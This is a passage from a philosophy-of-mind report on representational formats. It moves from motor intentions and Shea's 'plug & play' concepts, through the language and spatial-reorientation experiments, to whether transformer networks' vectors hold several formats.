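Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) found such a pattern. After the researchers explained the rotation and suggested how to counter it, participants corrected for it immediately, but their reaches then drifted away from the target. Taylor and Ivry (2011) repeated the experiment with 320 trials instead of 80, and by the end participants had almost eliminated the error. Some said afterwards that they had changed their aim to compensate. Day and colleagues (2016) asked participants to report where they were aiming before each reach. The automatic adjustment was greatest in the direction they had aimed most often and weakened with distance from it. The motor system had therefore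 learned around the intended direction rather than the direction in which the hand moved.

Shepherd infers that the intention specifies the aim in a format that the motor system can use directly. He also thinks the results count against deference, since participants override their motor adjustments. This second point has limited force, because Butterfill and Sinigaglia claim only that motor representations partly determine the content of intentions.

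The results are strong evidence that information from a deliberate aim reaches the motor system. They are weaker evidence about the intention's format, because the learning would centre on the same place if the intention were entirely sentence-like and a fast process converted "aim at the mark to the left" into a motor direction. Shepherd also considers the objection that he has only moved the problem, since something must now coordinate the two kinds of content within one intention. He replies that either motor content is conceptual enough to enter reasoning as it is, or people learn to conceptualise parts of it, such as the effort a movement takes. If that involves translation, he thinks we already know something about it from research on how children acquire concepts. This brings translation back into the account, and as Christensen remarks, it is then unclear why an intention should need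 both formats, because a translator could connect a propositional intention to the motor system from outside.

### Translation learned with practice

Christensen accepts translation and tries to explain how it might develop. Nobody can translate every intention into a motor representation. People can intend to do a backflip, for example, without having a motor representation that would carry it out. The link has to cover only the actions a person can perform, so it is less formidable than a general translator would be, and she can build it up gradually, starting with simple actions.

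Neurons that are active at the same time tend to strengthen their connections, which is called Hebbian learning. If a child often intends to grasp something while certain motor patterns are active, the two can become linked without anything in her brain having to interpret both formats. More complex links could build on these, and Christensen suggests that templates might provide a basis for tracking relations between whole systems of representations. Since simultaneous activity links only things that have already occurred together, the account needs templates to explain how the system handles new cases. This is the least developed part of the account, which he presents as a framework for later work.

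Logan and Crump (2010) asked skilled typists, who averaged 68 words per minute, to type either whole words or only the letters that one hand normally types. The typists were much slower and less accurate at the second task, and they seem not to know which hand types which letter. A typist's intentions therefore connect well with the motor system for whole words but badly for individual keystrokes, as one would expect if practice had built the connection where the typist needed it. An association between each word and its keystrokes would also explain this, but only for words the typist had typed before.

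Christensen's case also rests on evidence that thought and motor control overlap. Weigelt and colleagues (2009) had participants open drawers and turn over cups while memorising letters on the undersides. The movements impaired memory for the letters, which suggests that planning them used working memory. A patient known as DF, who had damage to the part of the visual system associated with recognising objects, could grasp everyday things normally but had difficulty choosing the right part, such as the handle. Christensen concludes that several levels of control lie between general reasoning and the finest details of movement, and that some of them work closely with conscious thought. If so, a translator may have only a fairly small gap to bridge at any one point.

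### Reasoning from a map and a sentence

The interface problem would be much weaker if step 4 were false, and ordinary reasoning gives some grounds to doubt it. Suppose a map shows three houses in a row, with a well at the middle one. A letter says, "Ann lives at the house with the well." It follows that Ann lives between the other two houses. Neither the map nor the letter implies this alone, since the map does not mention Ann and the letter does not say where the well is.

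The well and Ann can each be at any of three houses, which makes nine combinations. The map leaves the three in which the well is at the middle house, and the letter leaves the three in which Ann and the well are at the same house. Only one combination fits both, and in that one Ann lives in the middle. The inference is therefore valid, since an inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every case that the premises jointly allow. This definition applies to maps and sentences alike.

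Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy developed heterogeneous logic for reasoning that combines different formats. In Hyperproof, their program for teaching logic, a student works with a picture of blocks on a chequered board and a list of sentences about them. One rule lets her read a sentence off the picture, and another lets her add to the picture what a sentence tells her. She can therefore draw conclusions from the picture and the sentences together without first converting them all into one format. Mariela Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inferences with maps* (2021) uses inferences from ordinary maps and sentences as a model for how map-like and language-like thinking could be connected.

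A defender of step 4 could rightly call these rules small translations. Someone who writes "Ann" beside the middle house turns part of the letter into part of a map, and someone who thinks "the house with the well is between the other two" turns part of the map into a sentence. But this makes the requirement much weaker, because only the one relevant fact has to change format. A visitor might not need even that. She could find the well on the map, keep her eye on that house and then walk to it. She would have to connect the word "well" with the symbol for a well, but she would never have to write Ann's name on the map or describe the row in words.

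The example is a limited guide to minds, because the person who combines the map and the letter already understands both, and perhaps nothing in the man's head understands both his intention and his motor representations. Christensen answers that current theories of working memory describe a system that can bring different formats together. In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's influential model, one component holds visual and spatial material, another holds verbal material, and another combines them into a single representation of the situation. Christensen also notes that one can define a "superformat" that includes several others, as a labelled map does, so nothing in the notion of a format prevents one process from using more than one. But this point about definitions does not show that the mind has a process that combines intentions with motor representations.

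In Butterfill and Sinigaglia's example, a surgeon imagines two grips, finds that one is awkward and concludes that she will use the other. A motor representation seems to have given her a reason for an intention. They could reply that only her experience of imagining the grips enters her reasoning, and that the motor representations merely shape that experience. Christensen reports that they proposed something like this in 2015, by analogy with visual experience, and he objects that the contents of visual representations do enter reasoning, through working memory. With this reply, they would also concede that content can get from one format to the other in a way that is useful for inference, which is most of what their opponents need.

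Step 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim, although a mind that combines formats still needs some process that responds to the contents of both. The problem does not depend on format. In the lecture handout *Twin Interface Problems*, Butterfill assumes only that reasoning does not bring intentions and motor representations into harmony, and gives format, with a question mark, as a possible reason. In *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*, a chapter on how skill helps people understand the actions they observe, Sinigaglia and Butterfill say that there are several possible answers to the parallel question of how motor representations influence knowledge, but that we lack the evidence to choose between them.

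Some of the proposals make different predictions. Suppose that people learn four movements and four unfamiliar tools, and practise eight of the 16 possible combinations, with every movement and every tool included at least once. Experimenters then ask them in words to perform the other eight. If people rely on stored associations between whole actions, they should hesitate and make errors, but if there is a systematic link between the parts, they should perform fairly fluently. Fluent performance would fit both learned translation and a shared format. To tell these apart, researchers could study people whose motor representations are impaired. If action concepts have a motor format, these people should have trouble reasoning about grasping even when they do not have to move, whereas damage to a translation process should leave such reasoning intact.

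## Concepts and language as a link between formats

Intentions and motor representations are only one pair of states that have to work together. Someone planning a meal may draw on a mental map of the market, imagined flavours and practical knowledge of how to roast fennel, each of which may have its own format. Nicholas Shea argues that concepts connect them. On a rival view, associated with the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, natural language connects them.

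### Concepts as plug-and-play devices

*Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) treats a concept as a component of conscious, deliberate thought that can recombine with other components. In working memory it acts as a label, and any internal structure it may have doesn't affect how it combines. Almost any label can combine with any other, whereas most special-purpose systems are more restricted. The brain's map of space can represent which places are near each other but not how their rents compare, and vision can attach a colour to a moving object but probably not a personality.

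Each label also gives access to a large body of information. Some of it is beliefs that a thinker can recall, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Much of the rest exists only in how special-purpose systems work. The visual system, for example, tends to turn certain patterns of contrast and edges into representations of shapes. This process relies on how edges and shapes go together in the world, but the visual system contains no statement of that relationship that the thinker could recall.

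To use such information, the thinker has to run a simulation. Shea's model is the place cells described earlier. The system can disconnect these cells from what the animal is seeing and doing, run through several possible routes using only the links between cells for neighbouring places, and then reconnect the cells to let the shortest route guide the animal's movements. Shea thinks that concepts let people do the same with nearly all their special-purpose systems, so he calls concepts "plug & play" devices. Unlike place cells, concepts plug into structures at both ends, with a thought at one end and a map, image or motor routine at the other.

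He cites experiments in which people had to predict when water would spill from a tilted glass. People who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while people who imagined tipping the glass got it right. They had the information, but not as a belief they could reason from.

### Will the sofa fit?

Suppose a woman in a shop is looking at an armless sofa that is 190 cm long, 90 cm deep and 80 cm high. Her front door is 75 cm wide and 200 cm high. She wonders whether the sofa will fit through it.

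The cycle begins when labels for the sofa, the door and the act of going through combine in her working memory. The combination affects what each label calls up. If she were wondering whether the sofa was comfortable, its label might call up the feel of the cushions, but now it calls up the sofa's shape. The simulation also has to preserve the roles in the thought, so the sofa moves and the door stays where it is.

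If she only reasoned with the labels, she might apply the rule that a thing must be narrower than a door to go through it. The sofa is 80 cm one way and 90 cm the other, so she would conclude that it won't fit. Instead, she imagines standing it on one end, which makes it 190 cm tall, low enough for the door. Seen from above, it is now an L, with a seat 45 cm thick and a back 20 cm thick. She imagines pushing the back through the doorway, turning the sofa around the frame and bringing the seat in after it. If the wall is thin, the most that ever has to be in the doorway at once is the distance between the inner and outer corners of the L:

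√(45² + 20²) ≈ 49 cm

In her imagination the sofa clears the frame, without any calculation on her part. She classifies what she has imagined, and the result returns to working memory as a new combination of labels: the sofa will go through if someone turns it. From the imagined effort she also learns that this will take two people. She can then reason, without imagery, that only her sister could help, that her sister is away until Friday, and that the shop should therefore deliver on Saturday. Any of these thoughts can start another simulation, for instance of getting the sofa up the stairs.

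As with the villages' map and the sentences, going from labels to a simulation adds detail, and going back loses it. The added detail may be wrong. For instance, she may imagine the sofa's back as thinner than it is.

But not everything has to pass through the labels. *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) describes a "cognitive playground" in which a thinker holds representations of several kinds together and lets them affect one another. The labels start and steer the simulation, while her visual and motor systems can presumably exchange the sofa's exact shape directly. This reduces the problem that a hub can pass on only what it can represent. It also means the labels cannot fully explain how vision and movement share information.

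It is harder to explain how a simulation comes to reflect the way labels are combined. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same three concepts, but people imagine different scenes. Several computational models combine a vector for "dog" with one for the role of biter in a way that allows the original "dog" vector to be recovered. Shea thinks these models explain how the concept stays the same across thoughts, but not why the imagined dog changes. He tentatively suggests that the space in which a brain represents possible dogs has a dimension for roles like biter, so that labelling the dog as the biter selects one region of the space. This leaves open how the brain would learn such a dimension.

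### Criticisms and replies

Machery (2026), in a review that shares the book's title, asks what connects a label to its own body of information. Thinking about cats can make him picture a cat, but it can also make him think about poetry. If a label's body of information includes everything the label can bring to mind, the label for cats points to nearly everything. He also doesn't think it would help to count only information *about* cats, since it is unclear what makes a motor routine about cats.

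The test for translation suggests a partial answer. If someone thinks of a black cat and then a sleeping one, her image of the cat should change to match, but any thought of poetry the cat brings to mind will probably stay much the same. The label's own information would then be whatever varies systematically with the thoughts that contain the label. The boundary would still be vague, because a thought about a black cat might also bring a different poem to mind.

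Heemskerk and Piccinini object that the gap concepts are supposed to bridge is only a difference of degree. Shea thinks that combining a subject with a predicate differs in kind from combining the parts of a map. On a map, the closeness of contour lines stands for the steepness of a slope, so the mapmaker cannot also use it for something else. Combining a subject with a predicate, as in "the sofa is heavy", places hardly any limit on what can be represented. In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that spatial relations already vary in this respect. "Above" allows more combinations than "inside", since some things are too dense or too small to have others inside them. On their view, predication belongs on the same scale, at the end that allows the most combinations.

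They then use Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's idea that information moves between formats by lossy compression followed by decompression. A concept would link neural representations of words to the systems that generate images and movements. In the shop, it would compress the imagined manoeuvre into "the sofa will fit", and could later expand that sentence into a new scene by filling in the missing details.

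Shea's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* distinguishes compressing the items a system represents from compressing the relation between them. Compressing the items does not remove the limits of a map. If a brain uses the tendency of cells to activate each other to represent nearness, it cannot use the same tendency for other relations, however much it simplifies the places. Compressing the relation is more promising. A system that represents bumping, hitting and pushing might generalise to physical contact that makes something happen, and then to causing in general. Elisabeth Camp suggested to Shea that predication might have developed by relaxing such a relation further. If so, a sentential format could have developed from a more map-like one, but this is speculation about origins and would not make the two formats equally flexible now.

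Shea says little about natural language in *Concepts at the Interface*. In *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, Margolis lists several roles it could play. Language might be essential for some combinations of concepts, or it might only make unusual ones easier to form, since the grammar that produces "priceless golden artifacts" produces "colourless green ideas" just as readily. Inner speech might also bring words into working memory, where they trigger images. The images could change what the thinker says to herself next, and the cycle could repeat.

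Shea answers that he meant his account to be neutral between these options because the question is empirical. He finds it plausible that language makes combinations easier and that inner speech triggers images, and he calls the cycle a nice hypothesis about what it is to think "in" language. He is more doubtful that language is essential. People can remember sequences of locations around an octagon and notice a deviant sound in a sequence, and they may do so using general-purpose combination without processing language.

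Margolis also mentions people with severe language impairments who can solve arithmetical and logical problems. But the review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* finds that patients with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often have difficulty forming categories and solving complex visual-spatial or logical problems. The successes are stronger evidence here, because patients who fail may have damage to something besides language. A patient who succeeds shows that an adult can do the task with very little language, though she might still have needed language to acquire the ability.

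### Does the hub bring back a language of thought?

Shea's labels have most of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum use to define a language of thought. Machery notes that Shea does not commit to the language-of-thought hypothesis, but that his account requires thoughts with a syntax. In this report's terms, the labels have a sentential format.

Whether this format is central depends on the task. The shopper used the labels to pose the question, keep track of what was moving through what, and arrive at the delivery date, but not to establish that the sofa would fit. Shea also describes how someone choosing a path through a crowded party takes account of the furniture, her own body and the relations between the guests all at once. Reasoning from one or two premises at a time would be slow here.

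A defender of a language of thought could reply that a simulation doesn't settle a question until the thinker has put its result into labels. This seems right for conclusions that she then reasons with, but it means the sentential format is needed only for the first and last steps of the process. Shea's account therefore includes something like a language of thought, but doesn't imply that maps, images and motor routines are written in it.

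Shea holds that labels used on different occasions are the same concept if they connect to the same lasting body of information, even if their vehicles differ. Machery objects that if reasoning depends on the form of thoughts, as Shea says, a concept should be identified by its form. Shea suggested to him that a label could keep the same vehicle within an episode of reasoning but not across episodes. Machery asks why the vehicle would stay the same only within an episode. Labels like these would differ from the fixed vocabulary that a language of thought is usually taken to have. They would be more like letters in algebra, which keep their meaning for the length of a calculation.

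### Language as the joining medium

On Spelke and Carruthers's rival view, people share with other animals a set of separate systems whose contents do not readily combine, and natural language overcomes this limitation. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, explain why language would suit this role. It has words for places, colours, objects and much else, and its grammar combines them regardless of subject matter, as in "left of the blue wall".

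Jerry Fodor argued that language cannot extend thought in this way, because a child can learn what an expression means only if she can already represent that meaning. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reply that she needs to represent only the parts. She can connect "left" to her sense of the shape of a room and "blue" to her perception of colour, and grammar then lets her combine the two in a way that neither system could. On Shea's account, by contrast, such labels need not be words.

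### Searching a room while repeating speech

The main evidence comes from experiments on disoriented people. In a rectangular room with four white walls, two diagonally opposite corners have a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, and the other two have the reverse. A disoriented person can therefore narrow the location of a hidden object only to two corners. If one short wall is blue, she can identify the correct corner by combining colour with shape.

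In 1986, Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats searched the two matching corners about equally, even when brightness and smells distinguished them. Hermer and Spelke found the same in children aged 18 to 24 months in a room with a blue wall, but adults went to the correct corner. In later work with children aged five to seven, success was related to whether they produced phrases with "left" and "right", but not to age or vocabulary size.

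Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested whether adults need language for this. Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide some keys in a corner, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were. Throughout, they repeated newspaper articles aloud as a recording played, a task called verbal shadowing. They chose the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often, as the rats and children had. When they stopped shadowing, they used the blue wall to find the correct corner.

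Another 16 students clapped along to a changing rhythm instead. They did somewhat worse than without a second task, but they still used the blue wall far more than people who were repeating speech. To check that clapping was no easier than repeating speech, the researchers compared how much each disrupted a visual search task. They found no significant difference, but with only five people in each condition, they could easily have missed one.

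Two further experiments tested whether people who were shadowing had failed to notice the colour. The experimenters hid an object directly behind a blue or a white wall and then carried both walls out of the room. While still shadowing, 11 of the 12 people tested pointed to the wall of the correct colour. But when the object was at the left or right end of one of the walls, people who were shadowing usually chose the correct side but picked the wrong colour about as often as the right one. They did not combine the colour with the side, although both were available to them.

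Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the first experiment with 19 students. Shadowing again made them worse at using the blue wall, but they still used it more than chance would predict. The original instructions had told people only to try to notice something they would see happen. Another 19 students learned in advance that they would have to find a hidden object, and had a practice trial. Shadowing made no significant difference to their performance. This condition also varied the order of the tasks, so the instructions may not fully explain the result, but these students still combined colour with shape while using language for another task.

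In their second experiment, students pictured a block letter, such as F, and said whether each of its corners was, for example, at the top or bottom. This spatial task interfered with use of the blue wall more than verbal shadowing did, though the difference was only just significant. People performed as if the room had no blue wall. Ratliff and Newcombe's later paper, *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), reports that neither task interfered in a larger room. Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys, which don't have language, have also combined shape with other features in comparable experiments.

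Ratliff and Newcombe propose that people and animals always use both kinds of information, but weight them according to how reliable and useful they seem. A simple illustration shows how this could produce the original results. Let *g* be the probability that someone picks a corner of the right shape and *c* the probability that she picks one of the right colour, and suppose that the two are independent:

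P(correct corner) = g × c

P(opposite corner) = g × (1 − c)

If both probabilities are 0.9, she chooses the correct corner 81% of the time and the opposite one 9%. If a distraction lowers *c* to 0.55, the figures become 49.5% and 40.5%, much like the searches of rats and young children. This pattern can be explained without a barrier between systems. The account does not yet explain why shadowing lowered the weight of colour when the object was at one end of a wall but not when it was directly behind it.

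Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues accepted that people could find the corner without language, for instance by learning to look for blue and then turn left, if they had enough training or time to reflect. But one practice trial and clearer instructions are not much training, so the claim that adults can combine these kinds of information only through language is probably false. Language may still make people quicker to form combinations that they were not expecting to need, a weaker claim close to one of Margolis's suggestions. Spelke herself later wrote, with Shusterman and Lee (2011), that the role of language in human navigation is "not clear".

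The experiments also provide little evidence about format. Room shape and wall colour could be represented in separate systems that use the same format. Evidence that shadowing disrupts a task also does not show that the task uses words. Meilinger and Bülthoff (2013), in *Verbal Shadowing and Visual Interference in Spatial Memory*, found that shadowing changed how people remembered an array of objects. They suggest that people normally encode the array's rows and columns in a verbal format, but that the extra mental load may instead have caused the change.

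### Pictures and stories in the brain

A more direct approach is to compare how the brain responds to the same category in pictures and in words. Popham, Huth and colleagues (2021) scanned the same people while they watched silent films and while they listened to stories (*Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border of human visual cortex*). The films activated areas of visual cortex that respond to particular categories, and the stories activated a separate set of areas just in front of visual cortex. Along the border, areas that responded to a category in the films were next to areas that responded to the same category in the stories.

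This is good evidence that the content of vision corresponds in an orderly way to the content of language understanding. It would fit a brain with many short connections between the two, one for each category. But it does not rule out a hub elsewhere, such as the labels that Shea places in the prefrontal cortex, with links to richer representations in areas such as the anterior temporal cortex.

The result leaves open which format each side uses. A brain scan averages the activity of many neurons at each point, so two areas can respond to the same category while organising their information differently. An area that responds to stories might hold an image-like summary of what the words describe, rather than anything like sentences.

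Evidence about format would have to show how the parts of each representation vary together. For example, researchers could change a story so that the dog is bitten instead of biting, and look for a part of the brain activity that stays the same while another part changes with the role. Shea describes a finding by Frankland and Greene that comes close to this. Different subregions of the left temporal cortex represent who does something and who has it done to them. This could indicate separate slots, as in a sentence. But Shea points out that the finding doesn't explain what the biting dog and the bitten dog have in common, and a sentential format would need the same symbol for both.

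## Whether a network of vectors can contain several formats

Researchers can't determine the format of neural activity from brain scans, partly because they know so little about the processes that use it. In a transformer, they can inspect every number, and at first sight they find only vectors. The network therefore seems to have a single format, whatever its vectors represent.

### One medium, several uses

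The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. Every state that passes through a transformer is a vector of fixed length.
2. The same few kinds of operation act on all of these vectors.
3. Format depends only on how vehicles can vary and on what operations act on them.

A list of transformer operations in Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) supports the second premise. Besides adding updates to the residual stream, a transformer rescales vectors, multiplies them by matrices, compares them with one another and forms weighted sums of them. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the original entries.

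The conclusion does not follow, because two operations of the same kind can respond to different variation in the same vector. Suppose a vector consists of the numbers 3 and 1. One matrix may pass on the first number and discard the second, while another does the reverse. On Mallory's distinction, both numbers belong to the medium, and the format depends on which of them the operations respond to. Similarly, a laptop can store a drawing as a list of shapes, which it can enlarge without blurring, or as a grid of coloured points, which blurs when enlarged. The argument would wrongly imply that these have the same format, since the laptop's memory holds only bits and its processor applies the same instructions to all of them.

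Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a similar test for whether a state represents something at all. His map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing he does with the map depends on that information.

Every matrix in a network picks out its own directions, so if any difference in sensitivity counted as a difference in format, a large model would have thousands of formats. It seems better to group operations by the kind of variation they use. Two matrices that read different directions use the same kind, like two people reading different columns of a table. An operation that responds to a relation between two vectors uses a different kind, because neither vector has that relation alone. Deciding which kinds differ takes some judgement, as it does for brains. The reply shows only that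 one medium can hold several formats, so we still need a reason to think that transformers do.

### Directions and comparisons

Mallory argues that networks of vectors contain at least two kinds of vehicle: feature directions and the distances that attention compares.

Attention moves information between tokens. A transformer has many attention units, called heads, and each multiplies a token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token up to and including it, and adds the products to get a score for each key. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values.

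Suppose that a token has the query (1, 2) and that the only available keys are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The scores are 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Without the scaling factor that real models use, the weights are about 88% and 12%. Turning the query and both keys anticlockwise by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 0). The scores are still 4 and 2, so the head moves information in the same proportions, because it responds to the relation between the query and the keys. But a component that reads the first number of the query now gets −2 instead of 1, because it responds to a fixed direction.

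The head's score for a key depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors as well as the angle between them, so "distance" is not quite the right word for it. Both keys in the example are √2 away from the query, yet their scores differ. Mallory's point still holds, because a score is a relation between two vectors.

Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent neural networks, which process a text one token at a time and compress everything so far into a single vector. Recurrent networks have no operation that compares the vectors of different tokens, so they cannot use information that is only implicit in the relations between those vectors. He thinks attention is powerful because it makes this information available.

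### Is a map a kind of thermometer?

Mallory also finds several formats in a transformer. He calls some representations nominal, meaning that the relations among their vehicles mean nothing. A typical tokeniser, for example, assigns each word fragment a number, and fragments with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common. Other representations have an analog structure, in which similar vehicles stand for similar things. Still others are structural representations, in which relations among vehicles stand for relations among things, as on a map.

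Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, denies that the last two differ. On his account, a representation is analog if the magnitude that does the representing is a function *f* of the quantity represented, and *f* preserves order:

q₁ ≤ q₂ ⇒ f(q₁) ≤ f(q₂)

Mathematicians call a function that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism. A homomorphism can map several quantities to the same vehicle. If the liquid in a thermometer rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in steps of 1 centimetre, only 101 heights represent infinitely many temperatures, so 23.2 and 23.4 degrees share a height. Some theorists require an isomorphism, which pairs items one to one and would exclude this thermometer. Maley extends the account to several dimensions at once, so that it also covers photographs and maps.

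Theorists who can choose any relation will find a homomorphism almost anywhere. Maley imagines a thermometer that shows 0 degrees as 12 centimetres, 1 degree as 44 and 2 degrees as 5. One could invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, and the heights would then preserve the order of the temperatures. He avoids this by counting only magnitudes, which already have an order.

Mallory now accepts homomorphism in place of isomorphism. (His definition still contains "if and only if", which is too strong for a rounded quantity because it makes equal heights require equal temperatures.) But he maintains that, regardless of the number of dimensions, structural representation occurs only when a system uses relations among its vehicles to compute something about relations among the things represented.

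Suppose a network encodes the year of an event as a position along a direction, with 0.69 for 1969 and 0.89 for 1989. One layer checks whether the value is above 0.45 to determine whether the event came after the Second World War. Another subtracts one event's value from another's and gets 0.20, or 20 years. For Mallory, both layers use an analog structure, but only the second layer's use makes the representation structural. The first layer still benefits from the analog structure's tolerance of noise. He draws on Shea, who distinguishes organised families of representations from structural representations and argues that organisation by itself can make a computation such as addition easier.

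The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation and asks only how vehicles map onto contents, so his account doesn't depend on whether a system uses the mapping. But whether a network uses the mapping matters a great deal in working out what the network represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that structural correspondences are so common that finding one inside a network proves little. The correspondence may be a coincidence, or the network may use a correspondence with something else, such as patterns in text, that happens to have the same structure as the world.

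A difference in use may not be enough to establish a second format, though. By Mallory's own test, the two layers that handle years are sensitive to the same dimension, which suggests that they use one analog format in two ways. Attention's comparisons are a better candidate for a second format, because they involve variation that no single vector has.

### Lists, lines and circles

The simplest way to encode several pieces of information in one vector is to add their vectors together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that encodes "dogs" as (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" as (0.6, 1.8). The sum, (2.6, 1.5), encodes "dogs jump". A sum of feature directions works like a checklist, in which a layer can add or remove one item without disturbing the others, but the items have no order.

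A quantity can instead vary along a line, as the years did. Lines are less suited to quantities that repeat, such as months. If January is 1 and December is 12, the two months lie at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A network could avoid this by placing the months 30 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, with January at 30 degrees. Every month is then about 0.52 from the next, including December from January, and January and July are 2 apart. To move three months ahead, a layer rotates the vector by 90 degrees, changing (x, y) into (−y, x). January, at (0.87, 0.5), becomes (−0.5, 0.87), which is April, and the same matrix works for every month. The circle resembles a map because the relations among positions match the relations among months.

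Neither a checklist nor a circle can easily represent who did what to whom. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the success of feature vectors is incomplete until researchers understand whether and how networks combine them to represent relations.

### Cats chase dogs

If we represent "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1) and ignore the verb, adding the vectors gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum doesn't show which animal chases which.

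A role-filler representation keeps it by giving each position a vector too. Let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (0, 1). In a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, one combines each filler with its role by taking their outer product, a table that contains every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role. One then adds the tables:

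| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum of outer products | Sum of outer products × subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), cats |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), dogs |

For the first sentence, "cats" and "subject" give a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and "dogs" and "object" give one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). To find the subject, one multiplies each row of the sum of the two tables by the subject vector, a step called unbinding. The results, 1 and 0, form the vector for "cats".

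Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others, even if the roles are not at right angles. If "object" were (0.6, 0.8), the table for "cats chase dogs" would have rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead cancels the object and gives (1, 0), which is cats. With three roles in two dimensions, no such correction can unbind all three exactly, although McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be quite accurate.

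A network could also use a separate direction for each pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, and simply add these directions together. With 50,000 words and 10 roles, it would need 500,000 directions, whereas the tensor product needs 50,010 vectors, one for each word and each role. It would also have no direction for a word as subject if that word had never appeared as a subject in its training data. McCoy and colleagues think this scheme is unlikely and report experiments that support tensor products in trained networks.

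The tensor product uses the same vector for "cats" whether the cats are chasing or fleeing, as a sentential format requires, so McCoy and colleagues describe it as implicit symbolic structure. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite Smolensky's work on it as evidence that networks can combine ideas without explicit symbols, through a structure with no clear counterpart among public representations. Which description fits a given network depends on what its later layers do. If they recover fillers by role and treat each filler the same way whichever role it had, the vector functions much as a sentence does. If they respond only to the combined vector, its similarity to a sentence has little effect on what the network does.

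### Klein's case for a simple format

Klein argues that transformers have much simpler formats than people do. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise him, language models can represent causal and linguistic structures, although their own formats are remarkably simple in structure.

He defines a format by the operations one can perform on it and what those operations leave unchanged. For example, adding an item to a list always produces a new list, but adding an item to a set that already contains it changes nothing. On this basis he sorts formats into three families. Sublinear formats, such as sets, have no order. Linear formats, such as lists, have exactly one. Supralinear formats, such as trees, graphs and arrays, have more structure than that. He holds that human language needs supralinear formats, relying mainly on Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument against models that produce sentences one word after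 another.

Next he considers transformers in which each token can attend to all the others. If X is a matrix with one row per token, T is the transformer and P reorders the rows, then

T(PX) = P T(X)

Reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way, so a model without position information would continue "cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" identically. Real models avoid this by adding position information to the tokens' vectors, but the operations themselves still don't depend on order. Klein compares the residual stream to a sack of Scrabble tiles, each of which is a vector.

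Most models that generate text let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These have a property that Klein calls substring invariance. If X[n] is the first *n* rows of the input, then

T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n]

Later tokens have essentially no effect on what the model computes for earlier ones, at any layer. This gives the tokens an order, so the format is at least linear. Klein argues that it is also at most linear, because building a tree requires attaching later words to earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the vectors for "To" and "fish" are the same in both sentences because the words that differ come later.

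Klein uses automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they receive symbols, to explain how a linear format could produce fluent text. Suppose a machine enters state A whenever it receives a 0 and state B whenever it receives a 1. Replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B gives all its states in a single step. Work by Liu and colleagues (2022) indicates that many automata have shortcuts of this kind and that transformers are well suited to learning them. Klein suggests that a language model calculates the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text, though this automaton need not resemble the mechanism in human speakers.

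### Testing the premises

Chomsky's argument concerns sentences of unlimited length, but Klein himself points out that a transformer handles only finite strings, for which a simpler machine can be enough, and that many human utterances are short. This also weakens the inference from what people say to the format they use. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani recall a related exchange, in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that systematic thought requires a language-like format, and David Chalmers replied in 1993 that other formats might suffice within the limits of a task. Klein answers that brains have limited energy and that structured formats let them do more with it. This makes it plausible that people use such formats, but some of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments on object files.

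The step from substring invariance to a linear format is weaker, because the invariance limits only how the vectors of different tokens can affect one another, not the structure inside a single vector. Klein partly accepts this. He grants that his is "not an entirely knockdown argument", since a later position could carry the whole tree, but he sees no obvious mechanism by which a transformer could do this.

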